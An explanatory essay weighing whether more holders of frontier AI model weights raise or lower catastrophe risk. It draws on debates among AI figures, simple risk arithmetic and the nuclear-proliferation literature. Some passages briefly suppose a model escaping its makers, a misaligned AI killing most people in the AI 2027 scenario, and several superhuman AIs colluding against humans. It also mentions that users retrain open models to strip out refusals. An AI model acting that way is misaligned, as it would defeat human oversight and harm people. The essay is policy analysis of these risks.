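# Whether More Holders of Frontier AI Weights Make Catastrophe Less Likely

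## What it means to hold frontier weights, and the case for many holders

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, stored in a very large file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A frontier model is among the most capable at the time, and people in AI have disagreed for more than ten years about how many actors should hold such models. Some think the world is safer with many holders than with few, because many holders check one another, can defend themselves and are unlikely to fail all at once. Others think each additional holder is one more place where a catastrophe could start.

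Using a model is different from holding its weights. When a customer types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, the developer's computers run the model and send back only the answer. This arrangement, in which the weights stay with the developer, is called controlled access. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for open models, but it notes that controlled access lets a developer watch for malicious use, stop customers from retraining the model to bring out dangerous abilities, and cut off particular users, such as China's People's Liberation Army.

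A holder escapes all of that. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the developer sees little of what people do with it. Users can retrain it to drop its refusals, sometimes very easily, and if a dangerous ability turns up after release, the developer may have no way to take the model back. Supporters of open models accept these facts but also see benefits in the developer's lack of control. A hospital or a small firm that runs its own copy need not show the developer any of its data, and no company can take the model away. By August 2025, according to the same commentary, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

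### How holders multiply

Open release is the fastest of the four ways an actor can come to hold a capable model, because a single upload lets anyone with the hardware become a holder. Theft usually creates one holder, and the developer may not know about it.

A customer can distill a strong model without access to its weights by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. This produces a new set of weights with a good part of the original's ability, using much less computing power than training from scratch. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it.

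The remaining route is independent training, for which a company or state needs its own chips, data and researchers, and a lot of money. Routes can also be combined. A company with customer access to a closed model can distil it and publish the resulting model's weights, creating thousands of new holders. A ban on open release would therefore block only one route. A government that secretly trained a model and gave it to its army would also be a holder, and Amodei thinks this may be the most dangerous case.

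In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable models and keep the weights to themselves. The best open-weight models are Chinese. One of them, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Alexander (2026) estimates in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best open model is about six months behind the best closed one. So very few actors hold frontier weights (plus anyone who has stolen a copy), while anyone with suitable servers can hold a somewhat less advanced model.

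American companies had adopted the same pattern a year earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open language model in about five years, two days before it released GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta, which had long supported open models, delayed its largest one and cited new safety concerns.

### Domination, misuse and loss of control

People who argue about the number of holders often have different disasters in mind. Domination means a single holder, whether a company or a state, gains power that nobody else can resist or reverse. Misuse means a holder deliberately does harm with a model, especially through a cyberattack or biological attack. Loss of control means a model acts against its holders' wishes.

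More holders plausibly make domination harder. Other things equal, they also make misuse more likely, because a larger pool contains more people who want to do harm. The effect on loss of control is less obvious. Every careless holder is another chance for something to go wrong, but if the only powerful model in the world escapes its makers, nobody has a comparable system to oppose it with.

Many participants fear more than one of these. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he takes seriously both the worry that AI will kill everyone and the worry that it will make a totalitarian world government possible. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 percent. Amodei most fears an authoritarian state gaining permanent military superiority, followed by misuse and badly behaved models. Whether anyone publishes weights matters to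 the second fear but, he says, is irrelevant to the first.

### What the case for many holders has to assume

The pluralist case, the argument that many holders are safer than few, consists of three claims. They are often made together, but they rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

The mutual-checks argument is that no holder can dominate while others have comparable models. For this to work, rivals need models nearly as capable as the leader's and nearly as much computing power to run them. They must also want to oppose the leader, even though joining it might benefit them more. Finally, they must keep control of their own models, because a rival that has lost control of its AI can't use it to restrain anyone.

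One argument for many holders is that defenders with a model as good as the attacker's can find and fix their weaknesses first. This depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the harm that a gain in capability lets attackers do with the harm it lets defenders prevent. It also depends on defenders having the staff and time to act on what they find. Supporters who doubt that the balance favors defense can argue instead that attackers will get an equally useful model anyway, so withholding the weights only deprives law-abiding users. But that argument holds only if the other model is available when the attacker wants it, since withholding the weights still gives defenders an extra year if the substitute arrives a year later.

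Another argument for many holders is that they remove any single point of failure. If a whole economy rents its AI from two or three providers, one breach or hidden flaw at a provider reaches everybody. But spreading the weights helps only to the extent that failures are independent, and a thousand firms that download the same model all get the same flaws. Each failure must also stay small. That is a fair assumption when a firm's software breaks, but not for an engineered epidemic, since one failure among a thousand holders could be enough to cause it.

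### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave an early version of the case for many holders in December 2015, when they and others announced OpenAI. *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (Levy, 2015) reported that OpenAI, then a non-profit, promised to publish its results and charge no royalties on its patents. Musk told Levy that, given a choice between many AIs and a small number, "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said they would still be open for everyone to use.

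Levy asked what would happen if Dr. Evil used them. Altman replied that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones. He thought a great many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, but that if a single AI vastly stronger than everything else went off the rails or fell into Dr. Evil's hands, nothing could counteract it.

This argument relies on well-meaning actors outnumbering hostile ones to prevent both domination and misuse. It works when systems can combine their strength, so that a hundred ordinary systems can hold back one hostile system. Altman gave no reason to think they can do this against every kind of attack.

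The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, because anybody who could reliably *use* a superhuman AI would already have solved the hardest problem. He proposed a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any even race because skipping the tests is quicker. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes her work, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral, or whoever in the world is most careless, can download everything and switch it on while she is still testing.

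Alexander states the two assumptions this argument depends on. The first is that AI will progress from weak to superhuman quickly (a "hard takeoff"), leaving no long period in which many roughly equal AIs could balance one another. The second is that powerful AI will be hard to control. He grants that if progress is slow and AI is obedient, OpenAI's plan makes the most sense.

Even there he doubted that anybody needed it. Microsoft once looked like a permanent monopolist, but competitors overtook it, and he expected regulators to step in long before an alarmingly powerful company could defy the state. If an AI could beat the American military before the government noticed, that would be the fast world again, where he thought nobody should be giving research to malicious people.

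That step is weaker than it looks, because Alexander relies on the government to check a company that wants to dominate. This doesn't help if the actor that wants to dominate is a government.

### Buterin and d/acc

One of Buterin's main fears in *My techno-optimism* (2023) was that AI would remove the old practical limits on despots, who have always needed many people to watch their subjects and fight their wars. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential". He proposed speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, preferably ones that work without a central protector. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose very decentralized government has survived partly because mountains are easy to defend.

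d/acc is a narrower position than "give everyone the model". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) criticises people who want to decentralize AI but pay little attention to defense. He argues that where attack has the advantage, spreading power leads either to a constant risk of catastrophe or to permanent dominance by someone who offers protection. He would even accept central limits on computing power in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them running unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

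In the 2023 essay he also worries that "polytheistic AI," his term for the hope that many AIs would stay in balance, is inherently unstable. His evidence is Ethereum, whose community tries to prevent any single program from running more than half of the network. The leading program's share fell from above 70 percent to under 45, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it; many markets tend toward monopoly when left alone.

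He gave 80,000 Hours a more mathematical reason. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their capabilities never change. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose one holder is twice as capable as another, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. By the time the weaker holder's capability has grown by a third, the stronger's has doubled, and the ratio between them has risen from two to three.

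In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin nevertheless argues for spreading capability. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others; in its worse ending, a superhuman AI that does not share human goals kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the leader's capabilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors. He reasons about software in the same way. A superhuman bug-finder is a disaster if only the attacker has it, but if everyone has one, programmers find the bugs before they ship the code.

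He concludes that defense is hopeless precisely in the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore sees spreading technology enough to keep a balance of power as a safety measure, and the belief that open source is simply bad as a risk. He does not say that faster frontier progress is good as long as it is open, and he still wants superhuman AI to come later rather than sooner.

Much of this depends on who else holds frontier weights when the dangerous system arrives. Buterin lists three conditions: local forces that the hostile AI does not control must handle physical security, the AI must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so tightly that nobody bothers with defense. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with him about open source and the danger of building a single hegemon.

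They disagree about timing. Kokotajlo thinks that during very rapid progress a six-month lead is probably too much for the defenders to make up. He would feel better with several companies within three months of the frontier, at least one of which had an AI that was actually on humanity's side, but he doubts that a company could do the extra work to build such an AI and still keep up. In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson answered that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so six months might not matter much. Lukas Finnveden raised a worse possibility for people who favor many holders: if several superhuman AIs exist and none shares human goals, they may cooperate against humans and divide the gains.

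### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's answer

By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 had startled Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration was weighing action on open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models. On July 24, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter had 25 signatories at first. The list later grew to about 270.

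Most of the letter is about economics. It argues for cheaper access, more competition and customers who are not locked in to one supplier. Its warning about AI "in a few hands" is mostly about market power, and it hardly mentions the fear that moved Altman and Musk, a single superhuman AI that nothing can counteract. The security argument takes up two paragraphs. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also argue that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure", and that outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software.

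Defenders' need for capable models does not by itself justify releasing the weights, because a developer can give defenders controlled access. The developer could even create a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model before anyone else. To justify open weights, the signatories need a further premise, such as that no developer can identify the right defenders in time or that attackers already have a substitute. The comparison with open-source software is also loose, because nobody can yet read weights the way programmers read code to repair it. And while most software users are glad to install a repair, an attacker who prefers the old, flawed version of a model will keep it.

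Amodei published his answer on July 27. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to address his worries, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

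He agreed with much of what the letter said about access and competition. He disagreed that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and his main example was pandemic viruses.

Amodei made the modest claim that nobody should assume before testing whether attackers gain more; he did not say that they do across the board. But his position may be more restrictive than it sounds. As Alexander pointed out, the industry expects open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei praised models without them. If failing the mandatory test would bar a release, the rule would in effect ban the open models that the pluralist case most needs.

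Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include chip makers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel), cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave), firms that host open models (Hugging Face, Together AI) and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Free models create demand for chips, servers and hosting. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public at the time. In *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Yang saw an obvious commercial logic in Anthropic's absence from the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to defend its business model. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

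Commercial interest is an imperfect guide to who signed, though. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both stayed out at first but signed within days (OpenAI did so quietly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

### Why Alexander changed his mind

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026 and said he was neutral. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human goals, so people who tinker with open models are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. He added that if those companies did find one, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn everyone and prepare.

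He is more pessimistic about misuse than "neutral" suggests. He expects criminals to do real damage with open models, perhaps billions of dollars' worth by hacking, and he thinks governments will then panic and ban the models. But he expects that reaction to come after a small disaster and before a large one, and he would rather save political effort for dangers that give no such warning. He makes the same bet about bioterrorists, though he admits that very fast AI progress could prove him wrong. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point, because open weights are the only way users can truly own an AI.

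Much of this is a judgment about where campaigners should spend their effort. Alexander still thinks that open weights probably cannot last, but his view of how AI gets made has changed since his reply to OpenAI. He explains that he and other early critics did not know how important computing power and scale were. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, which would let anyone with an open model become a frontier laboratory. Weights instead come from enormous training runs, and downloading them lets a person use the model but not improve on it. Dr. Amoral therefore can't overtake Dr. Good by copying her current system.

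Downloading a model does not turn anyone into a frontier laboratory or make them a match for one, which also weakens the case for many holders. Altman imagined a great many AIs jointly restraining one that had gone wrong. The holders an open release creates would have to attempt that with a model some months out of date and a small fraction of the leader's computing power.

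## How total risk changes with the number of holders: models and the nuclear record

Suppose each holder of frontier weights has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these risks are independent. (This is a simplification, because holders of the same model share its flaws.) The chance that none of n holders causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, the total risk is 3.0 percent for three holders and 26 percent for thirty. Nobody knows the real value of p, so the percentages given here and below for holders of AI weights are illustrative.

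The formula works for years as well as for holders. If three holders each run a 1 percent risk every year for ten years, the total risk is also 26 percent. The cryptographer Martin Hellman uses the same calculation to show that if nuclear deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a child born today will more likely than not see a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime. He considers a chance of one in 100 million acceptable. So a small group of holders can still be dangerous if the arrangement has to last for decades.

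When the risk p from each holder is small, the total risk from n holders is close to n times p. Adding holders therefore lowers the total only if p falls faster than 1/n, so doubling the number of holders must more than halve the risk from each. If p is 1 percent with three holders, it must drop to about 0.1 percent for thirty holders to be as safe. A fivefold reduction, to 0.2 percent, would be hard to achieve and would still leave the total at 5.8 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for three holders.

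This condition is demanding but not absurd. A holder causes a catastrophe if it starts one, deliberately or by accident, and nobody stops it. Having more holders might deter each one from trying, or make an attempt more likely to fail. The nuclear literature is mostly about the first effect.

### Adding the risk of domination

The sum so far leaves out the risk of domination. If a lone holder has a 10 percent chance of achieving domination, and this falls to 10/n percent with n comparable holders, the combined risk first falls and then rises as n grows.

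| Holders | At least one catastrophe by a holder | Domination | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.3% | 26.3% |

Total risk here is lowest with three holders. If D is the domination risk with a single holder and p is the risk each holder adds, the total with n holders is roughly D/n + pn. Each extra holder adds about the same amount to the second term, while the first term shrinks by less each time. The sum is lowest where the two terms are equal, at n = √(D/p). With D = 10% and p = 1%, n is about 3.2.

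The assumptions have to change a lot before the best number of holders changes much. If holders are ten times safer, with p at 0.1 percent, the best number is ten and the combined risk is 2.0 percent. If a lone holder's chance of domination is 40 percent rather than 10, the best number is six or seven. With p at 5 percent, one holder and two holders carry almost the same risk, and with p much above that, a single holder is safest. Thirty holders is the best number only if D is 900 times as large as p. For a thousand holders, D must be a million times as large as p, so with D at 10 percent, each holder could have at most a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe.

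The 1/n is also a guess. Perhaps the second holder provides nearly all of the check on the first, in which case two may be the best number. Someone who downloads a six-month-old model may add to pn without reducing D/n, though an older model may also have a much smaller p. This arithmetic also doesn't show whether strong rivals would restrain a leader, race it or try to sabotage it.

### Who joins

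The least realistic assumption here is that every holder has the same p. When the risks differ, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of all the (1 − p) terms, so a few reckless holders can raise the total risk sharply. Three holders at 1 percent each create a total risk of 3.0 percent. Adding two equally careful holders raises it to 4.9 percent, while adding two who stole the weights and carry a 10 percent risk each raises it to 21 percent. Twenty very careful newcomers at 0.1 percent each would add no more risk than two at 1 percent.

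Total risk therefore depends on how holders get the weights as well as how many holders there are. Theft selects for people who are willing to steal, while licensing the weights to a few vetted hospitals selects for more trustworthy holders. Open release doesn't select at all, so total risk then depends mainly on how bad the worst downloaders are and how much they can do.

Supporters of open weights can, however, use the same sum to make a decent reply, which puts the argument from substitutes in numerical form. Suppose the two thieves already have their copies. Two careful newcomers raise the total from 21 to 23 percent if they do nothing useful. But if they reduce each thief's chance of success from 10 percent to anything below about 9.1, the total falls. When the most dangerous holders already have the weights, a careful newcomer needs to reduce their chances of success only modestly to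 justify its own risk.

### The danger of one-sided pairs

In the early 1980s, political scientists and economists argued about similar curves for countries with nuclear weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict between a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons may become nuclear, while two nuclear powers will probably hold back because each fears retaliation. On this view, a pair of countries is dangerous when only one of them has nuclear weapons.

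If n countries out of N have nuclear weapons, there are n(N − n) pairs in which only one country has them. In a world of ten countries, there are 9 such pairs when one country has the weapons and 25 when five do. The number then falls, reaching 0 when all ten have them. The second country to arm itself removes one dangerous pair, its pair with the first, but creates eight new ones. Newcomers remove more pairs than they create only after half the countries have the weapons. The real world is far from that point. Nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons, and a tenth would remove nine one-sided pairs and create 183.

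Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so counting them all equally exaggerates the danger. The word "selective" in the title therefore matters, because arming a nuclear power's main rival removes the imbalance in a pair that might actually have fought. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker concluded that proliferation has dangers, but that they may be smaller than those of one side having nuclear weapons and the other not.

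The fall to zero depends on treating a nuclear war between two nuclear powers as impossible. When all ten countries have the weapons, there are 45 pairs in which both sides have them, while a monopoly creates nine pairs in which only one side does. If war between two nuclear powers is just unlikely, arming everybody is safer than the monopoly only if a two-sided pair is less than a fifth as dangerous as a one-sided pair. With 193 countries, the threshold is about a hundredth. For arming everybody to stay safer, deterrence has to improve as the number of countries grows, much as the 1/n condition requires.

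### Bystanders, and the trouble with predicting a total

A year earlier, Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, had argued that countries outside a quarrel can restrain those in it. Sanchez (2010), in *Nuclear Presence and Crisis Escalation Stability*, quotes a later statement of their argument at length. According to that statement, a country that starts a war will be weaker when it ends, even if it wins, and other nuclear powers may then take advantage of it. The more of them there are, the worse the attacker can expect its position to be, whether they join the war or stay out of it, and the less sure it can be about what they will do. On this argument, each new nuclear power makes the existing ones more reluctant to start a war.

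This is a better candidate for meeting the 1/n condition than simple retaliation, because the restraint on each country grows with the number of others. But *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), by the same two economists, Brito and Intriligator, warns that knowing the direction of the change in each country's behavior isn't enough to tell whether total risk rises or falls. A model also has to predict the size of the change, which they thought most models in economics and political science couldn't do.

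Whether another nuclear state raises or lowers the total risk of war depends on how much more cautious it makes every country. If five countries each have an independent 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the total risk is 4.9 percent. Suppose a sixth joins and everyone becomes more cautious. If each country's chance falls to 0.9 percent, the total rises to 5.3 percent, but if it falls to 0.8 percent, the total drops to 4.7 percent. No theory of deterrence is precise enough to predict whether each country's chance would fall by a tenth or by a fifth.

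Brito and Intriligator also thought that proliferation would probably affect the chance of nuclear war most through accidents and other inadvertent behavior. The threat of retaliation does little to prevent a false alarm or a technician's mistake, so the original formula, with its constant p, may be about right for accidents.

Accidents and restraint may also be harder to separate than this suggests. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models countries deciding how heavily to arm when any conventional war might turn nuclear by accident. It predicts that the nuclear era will be more peaceful, but that the wars that do happen may be more aggressive and decisive, because a longer war leaves more time for an accident. If countries keep the peace partly because they fear losing control, some of the safety comes from the risk of accidents, and removing all of that risk might make them bolder.

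### Waltz against Sagan

Kenneth Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) is the best-known case for more nuclear powers. Waltz, a political scientist, first set out the opposing view that every nuclear power has some unknown chance of firing its weapons in anger or by accident, so more powers mean more danger, especially if responsible governments are in limited supply. This view combines the formula for independent holders with the point about who joins. Waltz replied that such arguments identify dangers people can imagine without showing how likely they are.

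Waltz's argument depends on a distinction between defense and deterrence. A country defends itself by making an attack difficult. It deters an attack by threatening to punish the attacker, which it can do even if it has no defenses. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made deterrence cheap and reliable. A country close to defeating a nuclear power is also close to being destroyed, so it can hope only for small gains, which aren't worth the risk. Leaders who know they could lose everything by a mistake take more care than the British and French governments did when they blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory. A country that can deter attack also has less need of extra territory as a buffer, which removes one of the old reasons for war. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes his conclusion that the probability of major war among nuclear states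 "approaches zero".

Waltz favored having many powers less than his subtitle suggests. He thought a world with two great powers was more peaceful than a world with several, because with several it is often unclear who threatens whom and who should respond. He worried little about new nuclear powers, partly because he did not expect them to become great powers. He also held that nuclear forces "do not add up", meaning that middle-sized countries cannot offset a superpower by pooling their weapons. Altman's idea that a great many AIs could jointly hold back a hostile one depends on AIs being able to combine their power in this way.

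Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who debated Waltz for many years, objected to treating a country as a single rational decision-maker. Military organizations manage nuclear weapons, and they have their own routines and interests. Officers may be too inclined toward preventive war and may neglect to build forces that could survive a first strike. They also run complicated systems in which some accidents are more or less inevitable. Sagan expected several new nuclear powers to have weaker civilian control than the United States. Governments that fear a coup promote officers for loyalty rather than competence, which makes their arsenals less safe.

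In terms of the formula, Waltz thought p would fall steeply once a country's rivals could hit back. Sagan thought the way organizations work sets a floor under p, and that the floor is higher for some new nuclear powers. If there is any floor, p cannot keep falling faster than 1/n, so total risk must start rising again at some number of holders. Waltz could accept this and still be right about the next few countries, because he was writing about a world that might one day have only ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear powers.

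### What the statistics can show

Among studies that use data on crises and wars, *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (Asal and Beardsley 2007) comes closest to testing how the number of nuclear powers affects risk. It uses cases from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of confrontations between states, and counts the nuclear powers involved in each crisis. It rates the worst violence that any participant used to handle the crisis on a four-level scale, and analyzes these ratings with an ordered logit, a type of regression for ranked outcomes. The controls include the number of participants, the gravity of the threat and differences in conventional strength. Crises involving nuclear powers were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of war kept falling as the number of nuclear powers involved rose.

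This is evidence for restraint, but it concerns the number of nuclear powers in a crisis, not the number in the world. A country that acquires the bomb may calm the crises it takes part in but also cause new ones, and a study that starts from existing crises would miss the second effect. Asal and Beardsley say that their findings don't show that adding nuclear powers to a crisis can prevent war, and don't bear on the other risks of proliferation.

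The result may also depend on how researchers measure nuclear involvement and violence. In a master's thesis based on the same database, Sanchez recorded whether at least one nuclear power was present, but not how many, and divided violence into minor and serious. She also checked whether the crisis recurred within five years. She expected nuclear weapons to have a calming effect but found no statistically significant one on either measure. Her test was cruder than Asal and Beardsley's, so it doesn't refute their result.

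*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of countries, using a very large dataset with an entry for each pair in each year. It found that military disputes and war were more likely when only one country had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped sharply, though the countries took more risks in smaller disputes. The results for war fit Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's argument. The greater risk-taking fits an older idea, the stability-instability paradox, that countries that feel safe from nuclear war become more willing to fight on a smaller scale.

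According to *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward 2017), Rauchhaus's 95 percent confidence interval implied that pairs of states without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both had them. A few decades of history can't support an estimate that large. It arose because the dataset had no war between two nuclear powers. When an event never happens in one group, an ordinary regression can't produce a finite estimate of the ratio, a problem statisticians call separation.

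Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the same question with a method designed to handle separation and found that pairs of nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear power had more low-level conflict but not more wars, which is some evidence against the theory that these pairs are the dangerous ones.

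"Not significantly less likely" does not mean "equally likely", however. The confidence intervals in Steward are wide enough to include a large protective effect, no effect and a harmful one. The best estimate depends on whether the Kargil conflict of 1999, in which Pakistani and Indian forces fought in the mountains of Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, counts as a war. The usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths, and the counts for Kargil are close enough to it that a difference of about a hundred deaths determines which side of the debate the best estimate favors. If Kargil was not a war, pairs of countries without nuclear weapons were 1.6 times as likely to go to war as nuclear pairs, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. If it was, pairs without them were about half as likely, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.

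Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, explain why better regressions won't help much. Between 1954 and 2010 there were 44 pairs of nuclear powers, 1,627 mixed pairs and 13,813 pairs with no nuclear weapons. Average conflict was highest among the nuclear pairs (0.25 on their scale, against 0.04 for mixed pairs and 0.01 for the rest) because countries that build nuclear weapons tend to have enemies, while most of the other pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Even among the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, and some, like Britain and France, were allies. A regression that pools all these pairs is mostly comparing countries that were never going to fight.

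Another analysis compared three hostile pairs (India and Pakistan, China and India, North Korea and the United States) with artificial twins built from other pairs of countries, to estimate how much conflict each would have had without nuclear weapons. Only one of the three was consistent with the idea that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict. The sample is small, but it includes only pairs for which the question makes sense.

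*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data to address a similar problem, the mixing of unlike pairs. The evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive was fragile, but the evidence that other countries are less likely to start a military dispute with a nuclear power held up well. The second finding supports part of Waltz's argument. It describes a benefit to the country that has the weapons, though, and a country can become safer by acquiring them while everyone else becomes less safe.

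Some of the fighting may also have shifted to indirect conflicts, in which states fight without confronting each other directly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, suggest that earlier findings disagree because researchers overlooked these conflicts. When they added a measure of them, they found that pairs of nuclear powers were significantly more likely to engage in them. A study that counts only direct wars would record these conflicts as peace.

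### Kargil and the shortage of disasters

Kargil matters so much because such cases are rare. According to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, the forces of two nuclear powers have fought each other only twice, at Kargil and in the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. People who have studied Kargil closely disagree about what it shows. India did not send its forces across the Line of Control into Pakistani-held territory, even when the campaign was going badly. Waltz's supporters would expect such restraint, but Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two other specialists. One thinks India held back mainly because it wanted international support, while the other rejects this and credits Pakistan's arsenal. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that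 the available evidence can decide between them.

The later record of the two countries can also support either optimism or pessimism, since their crises keep recurring but have all stopped short of disaster. Sood (2026), in the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, lists military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. He has no doubt that nuclear deterrence helped prevent a full-scale war. He also finds that India raised the intensity in the last three crises.

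There is very little data on nuclear war itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in the Second World War, against a country that did not know they existed, and that only a handful of crises since then came close to nuclear use. Forecasters therefore have no way to check how good their forecasts are. Steward identifies three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and Kargil. If each had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that all three would end peacefully was still 73 percent. By the usual statistical standard, three peaceful endings can't rule out a chance as high as 60 percent per crisis. He calculates that the record is consistent with a nuclear war about once in a hundred years.

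The number of nuclear powers has grown from one to nine without a nuclear war between any of them, which counts against the prediction that each new one would quickly bring disaster. But there have never been more than nine, and the conventional wars in these datasets are a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war, which is rarer and matters most.

### How weights differ from warheads

Sagan's argument about organizations applies fairly easily to AI, because companies and ministries also have routines, internal rivalries and staff who make mistakes. But unlike a warhead, a stored file of weights cannot explode, and many models couldn't cause a catastrophe no matter who held them. The arguments for restraint apply to AI much less well.

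Waltz called the slow spread of nuclear weapons "fortunate" because rapid changes can be unsettling. By his count, seven states had acquired them in 35 years. Each had needed reactors or enrichment plants, and its rivals had time to adjust. By contrast, a single upload can create thousands of holders of a model's weights in a day.

Giving everyone a copy of the weights on the same day might avoid the most dangerous stage of their spread. In Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model, that stage comes when about half the countries have nuclear weapons. A supporter of open weights could fairly make this argument, which has no real equivalent for nuclear weapons because nobody can arm the whole world overnight. But the argument also depends on the model's assumption that two sides with the same weapon hold back because each fears the other.

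An attacker fears retaliation only if it expects the victim to know whom to punish. A ballistic missile has a launch site, and there are only nine governments to suspect. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can be much harder to trace. If the attacker used a model that anybody can download, identifying the model hardly narrows the search. Extra holders may therefore raise p, because each may feel safer from being caught when more people have the same weights.

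Deterrence also requires an attacker with something to lose. Every holder in the nuclear datasets is a government with cities and a population, and Waltz's argument is about governments of that kind. Criminal gangs and terrorist groups have no territory worth threatening, and some people might welcome the catastrophe. These are the 10 percent holders of the earlier example, and giving their victims the same model does not deter them. The nuclear comparison is much more useful for large companies and governments at the frontier, which have a lot to lose and are few enough to watch one another.

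Finally, having a copy of a model doesn't by itself enable the holder to punish an attacker. Some governments could use one to strike back, but a hospital that downloads an open model won't answer a cyberattack with one of its own. If the model protects the hospital, it will be by helping staff fix weaknesses in its systems. In Waltz's terms that is defense, and he said that purely defensive forces deter nobody. But a fix doesn't need to deter attackers to stop them, so it works even if they are anonymous or unafraid. The nuclear record therefore provides little evidence about whether extra holders of AI weights could lower p in this way.

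## Who gains sooner when access widens: models of attackers and defenders

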